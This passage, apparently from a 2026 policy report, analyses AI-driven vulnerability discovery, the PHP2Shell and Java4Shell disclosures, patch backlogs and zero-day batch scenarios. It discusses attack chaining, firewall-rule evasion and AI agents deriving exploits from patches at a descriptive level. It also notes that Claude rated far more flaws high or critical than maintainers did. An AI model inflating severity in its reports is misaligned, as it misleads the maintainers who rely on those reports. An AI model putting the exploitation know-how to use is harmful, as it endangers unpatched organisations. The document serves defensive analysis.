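| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, about 05:00 | Cloudflare's firewall rules go live |
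| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes ready-to-run software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

Most of these times come from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which combines the PHP Foundation's account with Fastly's web firewall records. The time for Cloudflare's rules follows from DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı*, which says they went live about nine hours before disclosure.

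A self-employed consultant with no connection to the companies involved was one of the first people to post the CVE numbers. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic by accidentally breaking the PHP vulnerability embargo*, the consultant apologises and explains that a contact, who had heard it from someone else, had said there was no embargo. The warning had evidently reached people who had not been told to keep it secret.

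Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, had received the patches under the embargo. The PHP Foundation criticised it for giving attackers a fix to analyse while most users had nothing to install, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had consulted other researchers first and released the fix to everyone, not just customers. The scanning had begun almost four hours before the early release, so the release can't have started it, but it gave attackers six extra hours to study the fix.

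If 40 organisations share a secret like this and each has a 2% chance of leaking something, the chance that none does is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. With only two organisations, it would be 96%. However, a shorter list might have left out Cloudflare, whose rules were ready when the attacks began to spread.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total soon passed a million. Not all of this traffic was hostile. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third were labelled by their senders as defensive checks.

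Fastly also points out that firewalls had no telltale text to look for, since the attack works by making a request fail at a particular moment. Attackers kept changing their requests to get past Cloudflare's rules, and the company later began examining servers' replies as well. The rules probably stopped many crude attempts, but the number of attempts doesn't show how many would have worked on an unprotected site.

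### Did anyone break in?

On the day of the fix, Amazon said attackers had "broadly exploited" PHP2Shell, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*. But Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's director, told Reuters there had been no reported exploitation before the fix, and for several days researchers could not confirm any successful attack.

The two statements mostly describe different things. Amazon had detected attackers using exploit code, including against its honeypots (decoy servers meant to attract attacks). TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* notes that Amazon was still checking whether the code would work on real systems. Most of the public exploits didn't work reliably, partly because of memory randomisation.

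Amazon's most worrying finding was an attempt on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers leaked. It came through an anonymising service, and Amazon could not tell how the sender knew about the flaws. Someone inside the embargo may have passed on the details, or an outsider may have found a flaw independently. The second explanation is plausible, because Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had all found ways to attack PHP within two weeks of one another.

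Later evidence showed that the flaws worked outside a laboratory. In the week after the fix, Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity recorded attackers running code on honeypots, though the owners had set these up to favour the attacker. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers have used.

The security company Dream then found victims. On 23 and 24 October, attackers took control of 25 servers made by Palo Alto Networks in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. Twenty-four were firewalls and one was an internal server for managing them. Dream suspects a group working for the Chinese state. The attackers got into the internal network of an organisation linked to the US government and stole login credentials. Palo Alto's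 researchers confirmed the findings.

The attackers prepared by obtaining and decrypting the firewall's software, mapping the memory of nine versions and testing their exploit in a laboratory. PHP2Shell gave them limited access, so they also exploited Fragnesia, a Linux kernel flaw public since May, to gain full control. The whole attack took less than 15 minutes. Dream also found the AI coding tool Claude Code and hacking tools set up to use two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. It isn't clear how much of the work these did.

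Even with all this preparation, only about 10% of attempts succeeded, a Dream researcher says in Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*. That figure may be the share of devices taken over, since the attackers selected 240 vulnerable firewalls and took over 24. In that case, more tries might not have helped. If it is instead the share of individual tries that worked, a patient attacker could keep trying.

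These firewalls were a good target because every copy of a given version is identical, so an exploit that works on one will work on the others, whereas ordinary web servers run many different builds of PHP. Their owners also depended on Palo Alto for an update. PHP released its fix on 21 October, but Palo Alto had none for its firewalls a day later, according to Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026). Cisco was still checking 31 products and services and had not cleared any. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that the Fragnesia fix took even longer, with Palo Alto releasing it on 25 November, six months after the flaw became public.

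Most people noticed PHP2Shell because websites disappeared. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that couldn't update to take their systems offline. Thirty-two UK government services went offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* also lists outages at the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services, parts of Wikipedia and the Australian cybersecurity site that carried the official advice on the flaws. About three weeks after the fix, the article reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought people had exaggerated the threat.

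The shutdowns look more excessive in hindsight than they were. On 21 October, officials knew that a working exploit existed and that copies of a video showing it were circulating, but they did not know how hard the exploit would be to reproduce. Some sites also avoided an attack because their owners had updated or disconnected them. Break-ins can take weeks or months to discover, so the known total may be too low.

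### Black October

The PHP flaws were part of a run of problems nicknamed "Black October". A certificate problem at eMudhra, a company that issues website certificates, occurred within days of them. Attackers also compromised the supply chain of LiteLLM, a gateway that programs use to reach AI models. GitLab, where many programmers store and share code, fixed a critical flaw that allowed remote code execution. OffSeq dates the LiteLLM and GitLab incidents to late October.

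AI's role in discovery is clearly documented for only one of these four problems, the PHP flaws. LiteLLM is AI software, but OffSeq doesn't attribute the attack on it to AI, and people were compromising software supply chains long before language models could help. The month's events are therefore poor evidence of how many attacks AI causes, but they do show that problems with different causes can compete for the same administrators' time.

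More flaws followed in PHP and related software. On 23 October, PHP warned of a third route to remote code execution. It needed an unusual combination of settings, so the maintainers left the fix for their regular release on 19 November, according to The Hacker News' *PHP* (2026). A separate flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software, affected Node.js, .NET and the Windows version of PHP, among others. Some affected projects still had no fix at the end of October. The batch was small, but administrators who had just finished one emergency update had to start checking for others.

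### Java: three hours from search to exploit

After PHP2Shell became public, Calif's Quang Luong decided to look for a similar problem in Java, as TechRadar's *Java hit by major security flaw* reports. Luong used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-6 Cyber. Most of the agent's early findings were useless, but it found the critical flaw after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting, according to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026). Calif says finding the flaw took an hour in all and building the first working exploit two more. The AI cost less than $200.

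Java programs often receive data in Base64, which represents files and other binary data as text. Some versions of Java use special processor instructions to decode it quickly, and the code that does this could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Calif called the flaw Java4Shell. It is the same type of mistake as the missing length check in Tallybook, the fictional database engine.

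About 90% of the 500 largest US companies use Java, but far fewer systems are open to attack. Hacktron's *Java4Shell* lists three conditions. The system must run an affected version of Java, which excludes the standard versions of Java 8 and 11. It must have a recent Intel or AMD processor that supports the required instructions. It must also run an application that decodes Base64 that an attacker can supply. Many servers meet the processor condition because the affected chips provide much of today's cloud capacity, as Endor Labs notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*.

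When all three conditions are met, an attacker can easily crash a program, but taking it over is harder. The attacker also has to arrange the program's memory and get past randomisation, usually with a second leak of information, and this work differs for each application. Without logging in, Calif still took over six products in their default configurations, including Jira and Confluence, which many companies use to manage projects and documents. It also took over five others from an ordinary user's account. Oracle, which maintains Java with others, rated the flaw 8.1 because taking over a program is difficult, while Calif rated it 9.2 under a newer version of the scoring system.

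Calif warned Google, Microsoft and the Five Eyes intelligence agencies in advance. Some information leaked again, but Oracle released the fix on 17 November, less than four weeks after PHP2Shell had prompted the search. Calif published a program that checks for the flaw and kept its exploits for individual products private. Cloudflare added firewall rules the next day, but by default they only recorded suspicious requests. According to Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Cloudflare was worried about false alarms. The worry is understandable because so much ordinary traffic contains Base64.

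As of 18 November, nobody had reported an attack. The security companies VulnCheck and watchTowr didn't expect indiscriminate attacks, though VulnCheck thought attackers might find a way into particular applications, according to Help Net Security's *Java4Shell OpenJDK flaw* (2026). Many products contain their own copy of Java, which administrators can easily overlook. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, expects some systems to remain at risk for another five to ten years.

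### What kept the damage down

The difficulty of the attacks seems to have affected the number of break-ins more than the handling of the disclosures did. WordPress had the smoother disclosure. No leak was reported, the fix installed automatically on many sites, and technical details were withheld over a weekend. Attackers still launched mass campaigns within two days, because one exploit worked on every default installation. PHP had a leak, a video of the exploit, and three quarters of its installations on versions past their end of life, but only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed three weeks later.

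Luckily, the worst leak involved a flaw that was hard to exploit. If the details of wp2shell had leaked a day before the fix, attackers could have started copying the exploit while every site on a recent version was still vulnerable. Searchlight took some risk of such a leak when it warned its customers two days early.

This protection may also weaken. An attacker who wants to use PHP2Shell or Java4Shell widely has to adapt the exploit to many versions and applications, which is slow for a person but could be faster with AI. Calif had already built exploits for eleven Java products. Randomisation is harder to overcome, but VulnCheck bypassed it by combining the two PHP flaws.

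Early warnings helped most where a company could act for many others. Cloudflare's rules protected sites whose owners had done nothing, but only sites that used Cloudflare. The rules went live about an hour after the first PHP2Shell tools appeared, so a slower company could easily have been too late to block most of the early attacks. The rules were also a temporary measure, and both Cloudflare and PHP told owners that only an update would fully protect them.

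The oldest versions got the least help. PHP released full updates for versions 8.2 to 8.5. For versions 7.4 to 8.1, it released minimal patches, which users had to build into the software themselves or get from a supplier. The project released nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3. IBTimes UK reports that the search engine Shodan found about 884,000 internet-facing machines running PHP 8.1 or older, and could not identify the version on hundreds of thousands more. Several Java releases have no fix either, so their users have to move to another release.

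Defenders were also lucky that, in all three cases, the first people known to have found the flaws reported them. Kues's search cost $25, and brokers would have paid far more for the result. The PHP problem had been in the code since 2012 and on the developers' own list since 2024, with no sign of an attack until October 2026. The attempt on 17 October suggests that someone else may have found it only a few weeks later.

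## Can fixes reach users before attackers do?

The WordPress, PHP and Java flaws got far more attention than an ordinary flaw does. Typically, someone reports a flaw, a maintainer confirms it and repairs the code, the project releases the fix, and users install it. Attackers can study the fix once it is released, so a week's delay in installing it is often more dangerous than a week's delay in writing it.

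### From report to release

A finder can send a report in seconds, but a maintainer may need hours to check it. Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by 2 November, 1,452 had received no reply, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The Atlantic Council, a think tank, says security reports to the download tool curl have doubled in a year. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

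False alarms take up much of this time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines 34 reports that curl received from an Anthropic service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to judge nine. If each judgement took three hours, the 25 finished ones took 75 hours, or 12.5 hours for each real flaw. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be public since 26 October. This saves its maintainers the work of keeping those flaws secret, but it lets attackers see them.

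Lbath and colleagues measured the time from report to release in a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, above the programme's 120-day deadline, but the data for that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the steady median suggests that AI reports had not yet delayed fixes for ordinary ones. It is little evidence of how fast makers fix the flaws in AI reports.

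Chrome took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, fixes took 16 to 26 days, possibly because these reports more often included a working test.

These medians leave out flaws that nobody has fixed, so they can make a slow process look fast. A team that fixes 14 of 100 flaws in two weeks each and never fixes the rest still has an average of two weeks. In May 2026, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only about one in seven of those Anthropic had reported.

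A finished fix may also have to wait for the next scheduled release. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly updates, according to The Next Web. If fixes are ready at random times, this cuts the average wait from about 45 days to about 15. Releases are also getting bigger. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

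### Which reports get fixed

The share of reports that maintainers fix varies greatly with how the reports arrive. Lbath and colleagues compare programmes that select which reports to send, programmes that send them in bulk, and Google's OSS-Fuzz, which is part of the projects' own testing.

| Programme | How reports arrive | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2021 | Through the project's own testing | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
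| Big Sleep | Selected | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019 to 2023 | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Bulk bug reports were already a problem before language models could find flaws. Linux kernel developers fixed only a small share of the bugs reported by syzbot, a system that automatically reports bugs found by fuzzing.

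The comparison doesn't prove that sending fewer reports would get more flaws fixed, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in how serious and recent their findings are. Age matters especially for Anthropic, which had sent about 2,300 reports by early September and 5,087 by November, so more than half were at most about two months old. The 5% fix rate for reports sent directly will probably rise. But maintainers had fixed only a quarter of the reports in the row above it, even though outside firms had checked them.

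### Two counts of Anthropic's fixes

By 2 November, maintainers had fixed either 629 or 217 of the flaws Anthropic reported. Both counts come from Anthropic's website, which has a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding.

| Date in 2026 | Reports sent | Patched, on the dashboard | Marked "fixed" in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | Not given |
| Early September | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
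| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

The May figures come from an Openwall mailing-list post (2026) that quotes the dashboard. They include flaws of every severity, so they are higher than Anthropic's figures for serious flaws alone. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noticed the mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping.

The definitions offer a better explanation. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a patch lands after the report, but the ledger hides a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. Garrity could see which projects the 202 fixed entries belonged to, which suggests that Anthropic marks an entry "fixed" only after revealing it. KIberblick treats the 217 as part of the 629. If that is right, and Anthropic does wait to mark entries "fixed", another 412 flaws had patches but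 were still marked only as reported.

The ledger's other totals fit this reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists 4,866 entries as reported and another 217 as fixed. The sum, 5,083, almost exactly matches the dashboard's number of reports, so some of the 4,866 have been fixed.

The choice of count affects the trend even more than it affects the total. VulnCheck found 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard's count rose by 208. The count of 629 is the better measure of repairs, but it is still small. From May to November, maintainers patched about 23 of Anthropic's findings a week. At that rate, they would take almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a patch, even if no new ones arrived. The actual workload is smaller, because some reports are wrong and maintainers will choose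 not to fix others.

### How long users take to install a fix

Anthropic points out that a patch on its dashboard may not have reached many users. In Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

Organisations patched at about the same pace in 2025 as in 2023, despite handling more than four times as many cases. SC Media's *You can now nominate vulnerabilities for CISA’s KEV with this form* (2026) reports that Verizon counted 120.8 million individual cases in 2023 and 527.3 million in 2025. In both years, about 70% were still unpatched after a week and 35% after four weeks. Verizon's Alex Pinto concluded that telling people to patch faster was no longer a useful argument.

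Verizon also found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, so the 43 days probably cover only the flaws they finished patching. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws under attack and 107 days for others. Moody's counts from public disclosure, while Verizon seems to count from when an organisation detects the flaw, which could explain part of the gap between their figures. Moody's data is from February 2026, before Mythos Preview.

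Adding medians gives only a rough total, but if a flaw takes 110 days to fix and the fix takes another 43 days to install, the flaw is open for about five months. Attackers who don't already know about it can learn of it during the last six weeks, after the fix is released.

In June 2026, CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with listed flaws that attackers can exploit automatically on internet-facing systems. Ryan Dewhurst of KEVIntel, a company that tracks attacks, calls this ambitious in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026). Many organisations first have to work out which machines they own and who is responsible for them. Several teams may then have to approve the fix.

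### What a fix gives away

As with Tallybook, a fix shows attackers where to look. An AI agent can infer from the changed lines which inputs the old code mishandled, then write a test and run it on the old and new versions. It doesn't tire after failed attempts, and many copies can study different fixes at once, which helps when a release contains hundreds.

Lbath and colleagues cite two cases of AI models developing attacks from public information. Mythos Preview used public patches to write exploits for browser engines within hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each release came out. Michael Daniel, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that a demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach criminals'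 toolkits. He says each step now takes hours or days.

Open-source projects often fix code in public before releasing an update, which gives attackers clues about the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn these clues into exploits, which makes secrecy agreements less effective. A project could release the update first and publish the code change later. Attackers could still compare the old and new compiled programs, but this is harder than reading the change. Lbath and colleagues list this approach as an open problem.

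### Are attacks getting faster?

Published measures of attack speed disagree, largely because they cover different flaws. Lbath and colleagues use CISA's list, as does the security company Rapid7 (2026), while Garrity uses VulnCheck's. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts from the date of the patch. The most alarming figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website described in Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026).

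| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's list, by Lbath and colleagues | Days from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| CISA's list, by Rapid7 | Days from publication to listing | Median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck's list, by Garrity | Days from CVE record to evidence of an attack, for flaws of any age | Median fell from 120 in 2025 to 80 in early 2026 |
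| Mandiant | Days from patch to first observed attack | Mean fell from 63 in 2018–19 to 5 in 2023 and about −7 in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | Time until attack, for flaws with a publicly known attack | Mean fell from almost a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026 |

The two results from CISA's list may be compatible. Lbath and colleagues leave out flaws that CISA listed after more than 90 days, which lowers the median and hides any change among slower attacks. Their test is still useful because it treats recent and older flaws alike.

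VulnCheck's median can fall without anyone attacking sooner. Suppose attackers first use five flaws 3, 10, 120, 400 and 900 days after publication. The median is 120 days. If they never use the last one, the median of the remaining four is 65 days. The number of flaws attacked within 31 days was about 200 in the first half of 2026, close to Garrity's figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, so most of the change was probably among flaws that attackers first used after more than 31 days. The starting date is also imperfect because some flaws appear in a public advisory and come under attack before they get a CVE record, as Garrity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

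The Zero Day Clock probably exaggerates the recent fall. If it groups flaws by the year they became public, attackers have had five years to start using those from 2021 but less than one to start using those from 2026. A flaw from 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 can't yet raise the 2026 average. This would also explain why the site shows no flaw from 2026 that went unused for more than six weeks.

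Mandiant's negative number means the first attack came, on average, before the patch. A few zero-days that attackers had used for months could pull the average below zero even if most first attacks came after the patch. Most of the fall, from 63 days to five, had happened by 2023, before AI was finding flaws in real software.

The evidence doesn't clearly show that AI has sped up attacks, but attacks on the flaws most attractive to attackers were already so fast that they had little room to speed up. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average of three days from disclosure to attack. Organisations that need 43 days to patch were too slow for such flaws even before AI. AI may instead lead to attacks on more flaws, and Google recorded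 such an increase in 2026.

### A backlog that outgrows its team

Faghani treats repairs as a queue. The change in the backlog is:

dB/dt = a − r

Here B is the number of known, unfixed flaws, a is the rate at which usable findings arrive, and r is the rate of repair, which can't exceed the team's capacity. B grows as long as a is larger than r.

Even a team with spare capacity can take a long time to recover from a sudden batch of reports. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month and normally receives 10 reports. It can fix 10 extra flaws a month, so if 200 more reports arrive at once, the backlog takes 20 months to clear. If the team works in order of arrival, it fixes those 200 flaws in 10 months, but by then another 100 reports are waiting.

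| Fixes a month | New reports a month | Time to clear 200 extra flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20 months |
| 20 | 15 | 40 months |
| 20 | 20 | Never |
| 40 | 10 | Under 7 months |

Doubling the team's capacity triples its spare capacity, which cuts the time needed to clear the batch by two thirds. The order of fixes also matters. If 20 of the 200 flaws are dangerous and the team can recognise them, it can fix those 20 in the first month. If it fixes the batch in random order, each dangerous flaw waits five months on average.

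Sorting gets harder as the queue grows. In Faghani's model, once the load on the people who sort reports exceeds their capacity, the quality of their sorting is:

Q = 1 / (1 + γ × (L − 1))

L is the load on maintainers divided by their capacity, and γ is how badly overload affects them. If γ is 1 and the load is twice their capacity, quality falls by half, and the model doubles the danger from the same backlog. Inflated severity ratings have a similar effect. Garrity found that in ledger entries rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. A maintainer who trusted Claude's labels would have almost no way to choose what to fix first.

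Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems with AI finding flaws eight times as fast as before. The average backlog was 0.33 flaws per system when repair capacity doubled, and 0.88 when defenders only limited how an attack could spread between systems. Faghani assumed the capacities and flaw rates, so these results illustrate the benefit of faster repairs but don't predict a real backlog.

The capacity to repair bugs also varies in practice. Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in a typical month of 2025. But one project's spare capacity rarely helps another. Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects, and a browser engineer with spare time can't easily repair an unfamiliar database.

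### The cost of hurrying

Hendrix and Faler note that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly update for July 2026, then a record, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found. Customers therefore pay part of the cost of faster discovery, though they had no say in how fast AI companies searched.

Updates can also break working systems. Daniel says large companies used to test patches at length because they accepted almost no risk of disruption. Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million failure, which is an expected cost of $50,000. If an attack would cost $50 million, installing the update at once is worthwhile when waiting would raise the chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

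That choice may be right for each update, but the risk grows with the number of updates. A company that installs 100 such updates, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A hurried team may also have to do some of the work twice, since about 7% of 4,080 security fixes in an earlier study cited by Lbath and colleagues failed to remove the flaw completely.

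In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. Hendrix and Faler cite press reports suggesting that rushed patches were to blame. The organisations that explained their outages gave other causes. Microsoft described a technical problem during a routine attempt to redirect traffic, and the FAA blamed a routing failure for a five-hour stoppage, according to Financial Express. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the incidents were unrelated and that no hostile actor had caused them.

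Rubio's statement was about a coordinated attack, not bad updates. A hurried change could cause a routing failure, but neither Microsoft nor the FAA mentioned a security patch, so the outages are weak evidence about the harm done by rushed patches. Several large organisations could have failures in the same week by chance, and people were unusually ready to connect them after the PHP emergency.

### AI-written fixes, automatic updates and firewall rules

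AI can speed up repair as well as discovery. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers accepted every fix submitted by PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing repairs to older versions of the kernel. Small projects may not need an expensive model. On a benchmark of real flaws, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, while two OpenAI models fixed 81% to 84%.

Someone still has to check that a fix removes the cause without breaking anything else. On another benchmark, an AI judge agreed with careful human review of fixes 85% of the time, which is too low for unsupervised use on an encryption library. In one test, a model working alone also introduced new vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' time for review and release to become the limiting factor as reports get easier to produce. Results from Patch the Planet support this. Maintainers accepted most of its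 proposed fixes, but about three quarters of its reports had not led to a repair.

Automatic updates shorten the last stage. In older research that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates patched half of a group of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Silent updates can still be delayed if a machine is switched off or needs a restart. Automated tools can also update the components inside a product. Projects accepted 65% of these automated security updates, and 3% of the updates stopped the software from building.

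Automatic updates work best for browsers and phones, whose makers can test an update on a few users before sending it to everyone. A hospital may not be able to let its booking system restart without warning, and Tallybook's abandoned routers have no maker to send them updates. An update with a serious fault can also disable many machines before anyone can stop it.

Firewall rules like Cloudflare's can protect a website before its owner updates the software, and they are easy to remove if they block legitimate visitors. Dewhurst says providers used such rules effectively against the WordPress attack, but he recommends them only as a stopgap. If attackers get around a rule after a week, an organisation that takes 43 days to patch is then exposed for about five weeks.

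## What would a large batch of zero-days do if it came out at once?

If dozens of flaws in widely used software became usable in the same week, an organisation that takes 43 days to install a single urgent fix could no longer give each fix its full attention. It would have to choose which flaws to leave open, and the outside experts it normally calls would be busy too. The damage would depend mainly on who knew about the flaws and whether fixes existed.

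### What a batch adds to a single flaw

A batch usually exposes more organisations than any one of its flaws. Suppose that three flaws each expose 20% of organisations. If organisations choose the three products independently, the share exposed to at least one flaw is:

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

If the same organisations use all three products, the share stays at 20%. If no organisation uses more than one, because they are rival brands of firewall, for example, it rises to 60%. An attacker seeking the widest reach would therefore gain more from flaws in competing products than from several flaws in one product.

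If each attack succeeds against one exposed organisation in ten, the three independent flaws expose 49% of organisations but lead to break-ins at only about 6%. An organisation can also be harmed through an attack on a supplier. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from the credit-rating company Moody's. Among the organisations Moody's rates, the share hit through a third party rose from 19% in 2020 to 39% in 2025.

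A batch does more harm to layered defences. Suppose an attacker must get past a firewall, take over a server and then become its administrator, and that each layer lets through 5% of attempts. The chance of passing all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. A zero-day that always works removes a layer completely:

| Layers for which the attacker has a zero-day | Chance of getting through | Break-ins among 10,000 organisations |
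|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | About 1 |
| One | 0.25% | 25 |
| Two | 5% | 500 |
| All three | 100% | 10,000 |

Each extra zero-day multiplies the number of break-ins by 20, so a flaw that is nearly useless alone can be the most valuable one in a batch. Real exploits are less reliable than this assumes. If each of the three worked half the time, attackers would break into about 1,250 of the 10,000 organisations, which is still more than a thousand times the number with no zero-days.

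Victims also depend on the same limited pool of incident responders. Suppose that the world's responders can work on 500 serious break-ins at once and spend two weeks on each. If 5,000 organisations ask for help in the same week, the last 500 wait 18 weeks before anyone starts on their case. If the same requests arrived evenly over 20 weeks, almost nobody would wait.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed on a small scale what can happen when many computers fail at once. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but these included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines couldn't start properly to receive the correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, and full recovery took many organisations days. The insurer Parametrix estimated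 the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

The CrowdStrike failure was an easy case in some respects, because it had one cause, the company knew how to fix it, and nobody was trying to break the machines again. In an attack using a batch of zero-days, responders might restore a server from a backup, only for the attacker to return through a flaw the responders hadn't yet found.

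### Four ways a batch could come out

The same 100 flaws could reach the world in very different ways:

| Case | Who can use the flaws at first | Do defenders know? | Do fixes exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker uses them together | The attacker | No | No |
| Someone steals or leaks a stockpile | The thief, or everyone if the thief publishes it | Only if someone notices | For some flaws, perhaps |
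| Defenders publish everything on one day | Everyone | Yes | For some flaws |
| Defenders release fixes in stages | Anyone who studies a released fix | Yes, as each fix appears | Yes, for each flaw made public |

### One attacker uses the batch

A thief and a saboteur would use the same batch differently. Cl0p, a criminal group active since 2020, is the best guide to what a thief would do. People have linked it to attacks on GoAnywhere and three other file-transfer products, made by Accellion, Progress and Cleo, and to the 2025 attacks on Oracle's business software. The Hacker News reports that some of Cl0p's earlier campaigns had hundreds of victims, while Google believed the Oracle campaign had dozens.

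Victims see nothing in the first hours of such a campaign. The attackers choose products that can be reached from the internet and store sensitive data, so they can copy the data without moving further into the victim's network. Several weeks later (about seven in the Oracle case), they demand money from many victims at once. They may publish the stolen data weeks after that, and lawsuits and investigations continue for months.

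Cl0p did this with a zero-day or a few flaws in one product at a time. With a batch, a similar group could steal from the users of ten products in the same week. It would probably use a few flaws and keep the rest for later, because each use risks revealing a flaw and the group could negotiate with only so many victims. It would lose some of the flaws it kept as others discovered them. Defenders who fixed the first flaws might think the danger was over while the group still had dozens more.

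A saboteur has more reason to use everything at once, because the first attack would put defenders on alert. In the first hours, machines would fail in many organisations, and nobody would know how the attacker had got in. Owners could disconnect systems but would have no fix to install. Over the following weeks, investigators would find the flaws one by one by examining damaged machines, while software makers wrote emergency fixes and organisations rebuilt their systems. Any flaw that investigators missed could let the attacker back in months later.

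A cyberattack on a single company can cause very large losses, even without a batch of zero-days. An attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks from 1 September 2025. Uddagiri's *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0* reports that Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost at about £1.9 billion. Twenty such stoppages would cost £38 billion if the losses added up. The total could be higher if the companies competed for the same responders, or lower if they shared suppliers whose losses would otherwise be counted twice.

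### Someone steals or leaks a stockpile

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of Windows exploits it had taken from the US National Security Agency. The best known, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service to run code on another machine without a password.

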